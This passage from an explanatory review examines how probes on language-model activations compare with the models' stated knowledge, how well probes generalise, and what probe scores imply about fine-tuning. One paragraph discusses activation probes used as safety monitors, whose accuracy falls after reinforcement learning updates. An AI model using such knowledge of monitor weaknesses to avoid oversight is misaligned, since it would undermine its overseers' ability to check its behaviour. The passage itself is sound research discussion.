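The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. If a model passed each test 90% of the time, independently, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%. The tests are far from independent, though, because a model that can answer one question about a fact can usually answer others. The pattern of failures is better evidence than the totals. The leading models encoded rare facts almost as well as popular ones but had much more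 difficulty recalling them. Models answered reverse questions less well than direct ones, but did equally well on both when they could choose from a list.

In these studies, the gap shrinks with model size on some tasks and stays the same or widens on others. The model's family, its later training and the form of the question often matter more than its size.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

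A probe score on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do on unfamiliar ones. The bird classifier would have the same probe score whether it was later shown waterbirds on lakes or on lawns. To predict its answers, we would need to know how much weight it gives to shape and to background. We can learn this from interventions that test whether the model uses a feature, or by showing it birds in unusual places. For a language model, we would also need to know what task it will need the information for. For example, a swap that changed Claude's answer about the language of a passage did not change the language it wrote in.

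A probe may also fail on new inputs. *LLMs Know More than They Show* found that classifiers trained on activations to detect a model's errors did not generalise across datasets, and concluded that models encode truthfulness in several ways rather than one universal way. Updating the model can also make a probe less accurate. During reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted before training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each step fell only to 0.792. A company that relies on a probe as a monitor would have to retest it after each update. It would also have to check that the probe's labels describe the model's behaviour, since many safety labels describe only the text that a model reads.

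When a model answers poorly, a high probe score may still indicate how quickly it could improve. The three models in the geometry study needed only 400 labelled pairs to perform about as well as their probes. Tests of a model's current outputs could therefore underestimate what someone could get from it with a little fine-tuning. The study does not establish that the probe score predicts how quickly a model learns, because every model it tested had a high score. Researchers would need to fine-tune models with high and low probe scores on the same few examples and see whether the high-scoring models learned faster.
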